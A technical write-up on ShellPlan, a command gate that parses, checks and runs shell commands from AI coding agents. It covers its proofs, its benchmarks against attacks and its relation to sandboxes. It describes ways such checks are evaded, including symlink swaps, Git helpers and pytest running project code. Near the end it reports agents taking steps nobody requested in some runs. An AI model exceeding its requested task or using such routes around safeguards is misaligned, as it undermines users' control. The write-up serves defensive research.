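ShellPlan, which Li published with the ParseGap tests in November 2026, replaces Bash for the commands it accepts. It doesn't accept the example line that begins with `cd docs`, because it can't yet track a change of folder. An agent could request the same search from the project folder like this:

`timeout 30 grep -n "TO DO" docs/*.md > todo.txt`

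Under a policy that permits `grep` and writing in the project, ShellPlan handles this line in six steps:

1. **Compile.** ShellPlan parses the line once into a plan. It accepts simple commands joined by `;`, `&&`, `||` or `|`, and they may contain variables, wildcards, redirections and nested commands. Each program's name must be plain text. ShellPlan escalates loops and other syntax outside this subset.
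2. **Check the plan.** ShellPlan finds `grep` behind the `timeout` wrapper and compares its options and operands with a utility specification. It also checks that `todo.txt` is inside the project and doesn't belong to Git's own files. If any part of the plan fails, nothing in the line runs.
3. **Expand.** ShellPlan replaces `docs/*.md` with the names of the matching files, following Bash's rules.
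4. **Recheck.** It compares the expanded arguments with the specification again and confirms that the `grep` program file is outside the project. If expansion has added an option that the specification doesn't permit, the command stops here.
5. **Open the output file.** It verifies the path to `todo.txt` again while opening it.
6. **Start the program.** It passes the argument list to the operating system through `execve`.

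ShellPlan expands each command only when execution reaches it, so if the third command in a line fails the recheck, the first two have already run.

The specifications cover 20 programs, including `find` and six read-only Git subcommands. Some programs need extra checks. Git can start helper programs named in a repository's settings, so ShellPlan reads those settings and stops if any setting isn't on a list of harmless ones. The text editor `sed` takes a small program as an argument. ShellPlan tests that program with `sed`'s sandbox option, which rejects instructions to run commands or use other files.

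Opening the output file takes the most care, because an attacker could replace a folder with a symbolic link just after the check. ShellPlan opens the folders on the path one at a time, starting from the project folder. It refuses to follow links and compares each folder's identifying numbers with those it recorded earlier. It then opens the file without erasing anything and confirms that it is an ordinary file with only one name before erasing the old contents. Once a program has opened a file, Linux keeps the program connected to that file even if the path changes, so a later swap doesn't affect the write.

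### What the two theorems promise

Li proves two theorems about this design. The first, called single interpretation, limits what ShellPlan can start. If ShellPlan refuses a line before execution, it starts none of the line's commands and opens none of its redirection files. If it accepts the line, every program it starts directly is either a command that passed all the checks or one of a few fixed probes, such as the one that reads Git's settings. No part of the original text reaches a shell. The proof uses induction, which works because a nested command is always smaller than the command that contains it.

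This theorem doesn't limit what a program does after it starts. The second theorem, effect containment, applies when every command in the plan has a specification. Under it, the plan can change only redirection targets that have passed the checks, temporary files that `sort` creates and Git's index. It can run only the checked commands, the fixed probes and any helpers that trusted settings call for.

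Effect containment depends on two assumptions:

- The inherited environment variables, and the settings and programs outside the project, are trustworthy.
- Each specified program interprets its options and behaves as its specification describes.

Li tested the second assumption on the installed programs. ShellPlan and the programs agreed on whether each of 1,213 options takes a value, though an earlier round of tests had found nine disagreements. Git started no unexpected program in 765 runs that covered every repository setting on the permitted list. A new version of any program could behave differently, so the builder would have to repeat the tests after an update.

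The theorem covers writing files and starting programs, but not reading files. Li's threat model excludes a permitted command reading a private file outside the project. If `docs/guide.md` is a link to such a file, `grep` will follow it, because ShellPlan verifies only the files it opens itself.

A proof about a design doesn't rule out mistakes in the code. In two rounds of line-by-line review, Li found 14 security faults in earlier versions of ShellPlan, including some that involved changing a path after authorization. Review of the final version found one more, in which ShellPlan failed to recognize certain Git files behind symbolic links and allowed writes to them.

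Li also ran the final version 1,000 times while another program kept swapping a folder for a link that led outside the project. No write landed outside the project. But in 741 of the runs, ShellPlan crashed because a folder had disappeared during the check, and only 15 ended with the refusal designed for this situation. The crashes were safe, but they make the test weaker evidence for the path check than 1,000 runs without crashes would be.

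### Attacks stopped and work lost

Li's six static test sets contain 4,174 commands that have a prohibited effect when Bash runs them, and ShellPlan allowed none of them. Li both designed ShellPlan and assembled the test sets, and an early version of ShellPlan failed many cases in one set. Automatic mutation produced 2,685 of the commands, so the full collection represents far fewer separate ideas. ShellPlan also allowed none of 207 harmful commands from rounds in which several models tried to defeat it.

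In Li's ten-model benchmark, ShellPlan stopped every attack, but the agents also completed the fewest harmless tasks with it.

| Protection | Successful attacks, of 90 | Harmless tasks completed, of 100 | Median checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | 0 |
| Roo Code's gate | 56 | 84 | 2.11 ms |
| Model judge | 6 | 87 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

Models completed 19 fewer tasks under ShellPlan than with no gate, but the loss was mostly among weaker models. The six frontier models completed all 36 of their standard development tasks under ShellPlan, as they did without a gate. The four smaller models completed 18 of their 40 harmless tasks with the gate, down from 33 without one.

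Four of the ten harmless tasks asked the models to use shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support. ShellPlan escalated the first attempt in all 40 runs of these tasks, but the models still completed the task in 25 of the runs by rewriting the command or using another tool. This supports the idea that a strict grammar suits agents, provided the model can rephrase a refused command.

ShellPlan did equally well in the larger test of 250 attack runs. No attack succeeded, although the models issued shell commands in 208 of the runs. Li ran ShellPlan in a separate batch from the other gates in this test, so the comparison with them is slightly less direct.

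### How much of an agent's real work it accepts

ShellPlan escalated 12 (7.45%) of the 161 read-only commands on Li's own list and allowed none of the 316 other commands. It escalated a much larger share of the read-only steps in recorded agent sessions, 221 of 564 (39.2%), and accepted the other 343 (60.8%).

Most of the escalations had one of two causes. The `cd` command accounted for 130 and `nl`, a program that prints a file with line numbers, for 68, which makes 198 of the 221. If ShellPlan supported both, its coverage would rise to at most

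(343 + 198) / 564 = 541 / 564 ≈ 95.9%.

This is an upper limit because a line that begins with `cd` may contain something else that ShellPlan doesn't accept. Supporting `nl` requires only a new specification, but on its own would raise coverage to at most 72.9%. Supporting `cd` takes more work, since the gate has to track which folder each later path starts from.

Acceptance rates also differed widely between agents. In the 12 sessions recorded with OpenHands, every command began by changing to the project folder, so ShellPlan accepted none of the 108 read-only steps. In the other 48 sessions it accepted 343 of 456 (75.2%), slightly more than Codex's gate (73.0%). A harness that sets the working folder separately, instead of using `cd` in each command, would avoid much of this problem.

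ShellPlan accepted even fewer of the commands in NL2Bash, a collection of shell commands with English descriptions. It accepted 434 of 1,523, or 28.5%. The collection includes many commands that write files, so a read-only gate should refuse some of them.

ShellPlan's output also has to match Bash's. For the sessions, Li compared 343 accepted commands with Bash in the same state, a figure that matches the number of accepted steps by coincidence, and every result was identical. Elsewhere, Li found two mismatches. One concerns a nested command inside a pipeline:

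`echo "hello world" | echo test=$(cat)`

Bash prints `test=hello world` because the nested `cat` reads what the first `echo` sent. ShellPlan gives `cat` empty input and prints `test=`. In the other mismatch, ShellPlan drops an extra slash that Bash keeps when printing certain folder names. Neither mismatch causes a prohibited effect. Li predicted before the NL2Bash test that there would be no mismatches, and the pipeline case disproved this.

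### Why the sandbox has to stay on

A gate that runs exactly what it approved can still approve something whose effects it can't determine. Li added the test tool `pytest` and the comparison tool `diff` to the read-only policy and replayed the same sessions. ShellPlan then accepted 398 commands. Of these, 44 changed files in ways the policy prohibited, and all 44 were `pytest` runs. None of the 348 accepted commands with specifications made prohibited changes, apart from the updates to Git's index that Li had excluded in advance.

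No improvement to the parser would have prevented those changes, because `pytest` runs the project's own code. A sandbox can limit what that code does, and it can also keep ShellPlan's first assumption true. If a test could change the user's settings outside the project, later commands would run with settings an attacker chose, and the effect-containment theorem would no longer apply to those commands.

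The gate's verdict should therefore not affect the sandbox. Suppose a gate wrongly allows 2% of harmful commands and the sandbox fails to stop a tenth of those. With both active, 0.2% of harmful commands succeed. If an allow verdict turns off the sandbox, as it does in Codex, all 2% succeed, because the sandbox is off for every command the gate wrongly allows. ShellPlan never changes the sandbox's settings. A program that needs the network can get a separate, narrower exception.

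Sandboxes have flaws too. Rashidi cites a 2024 flaw in runc, the software that runs many containers. It let a specially made container reach the host's files. A gate in front of the sandbox reduces the number of hostile programs that can exploit such a flaw.

### What a sandbox permits

A sandbox usually has to let the agent write in the project folder so that it can do its job. Li had Codex run four harmful operations with its writable sandbox active, including one that deleted the project's source folder, and all four succeeded. ShellPlan escalated all four of the same commands but allowed the agent to write a short text file. The two policies weren't equivalent, because ShellPlan permits much less writing than Codex's sandbox does. In another test, ShellPlan allowed only 2 of 20 changes to ordinary project files, so an agent would need a separate editing tool for most of its work.

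Such a tool may also be outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, while its permission rules also cover file edits, web requests and calls to tool servers.

| Action | Gate | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| `grep` overwrites a project file through a redirection | Can ask first | Permits it |
| Project tests write to the home folder | Detects only the call to the test tool | Can block it |
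| Claude's editing tool changes a file | Applies the file rules | Doesn't apply |
| A program uploads project files to a permitted host | Can ask, if the arguments show the upload | Permits it |

OpenAI says the sandbox limits what Codex can do, and approvals mainly govern requests to go beyond those limits. This spares the user many prompts but leaves changes inside the project largely unreviewed. This approach works best when the project has a recent backup or the agent works on a copy.

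Snapshots can provide that backup automatically. Rashidi describes a sandbox that groups an agent's actions into reversible units. In its developers' own tests, it restored the earlier state every time. Another system can save or restore a state in under ten milliseconds, which is fast enough to take a snapshot before every command. Restoring files doesn't unsend an email or recover data that a program has already sent, so a gate still has to check those requests before they leave the machine.

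It is hard to say how much protection each layer adds. None of the five isolation papers and six access-control papers in Rashidi's review compared the two approaches on a shared benchmark. Li's tests of Codex began to fill this gap by running the same cases with the sandbox alone and with allow rules added.

Some unwanted actions can pass both layers. Rashidi cites a study in which agents took steps nobody had requested while working on harmless tasks. Claude Code did this in none of the runs when the prompt stated what the agent was authorized to do, and in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that statement. Each extra step was within the agent's permissions, so neither a correct parse nor a sandbox would have stopped it.
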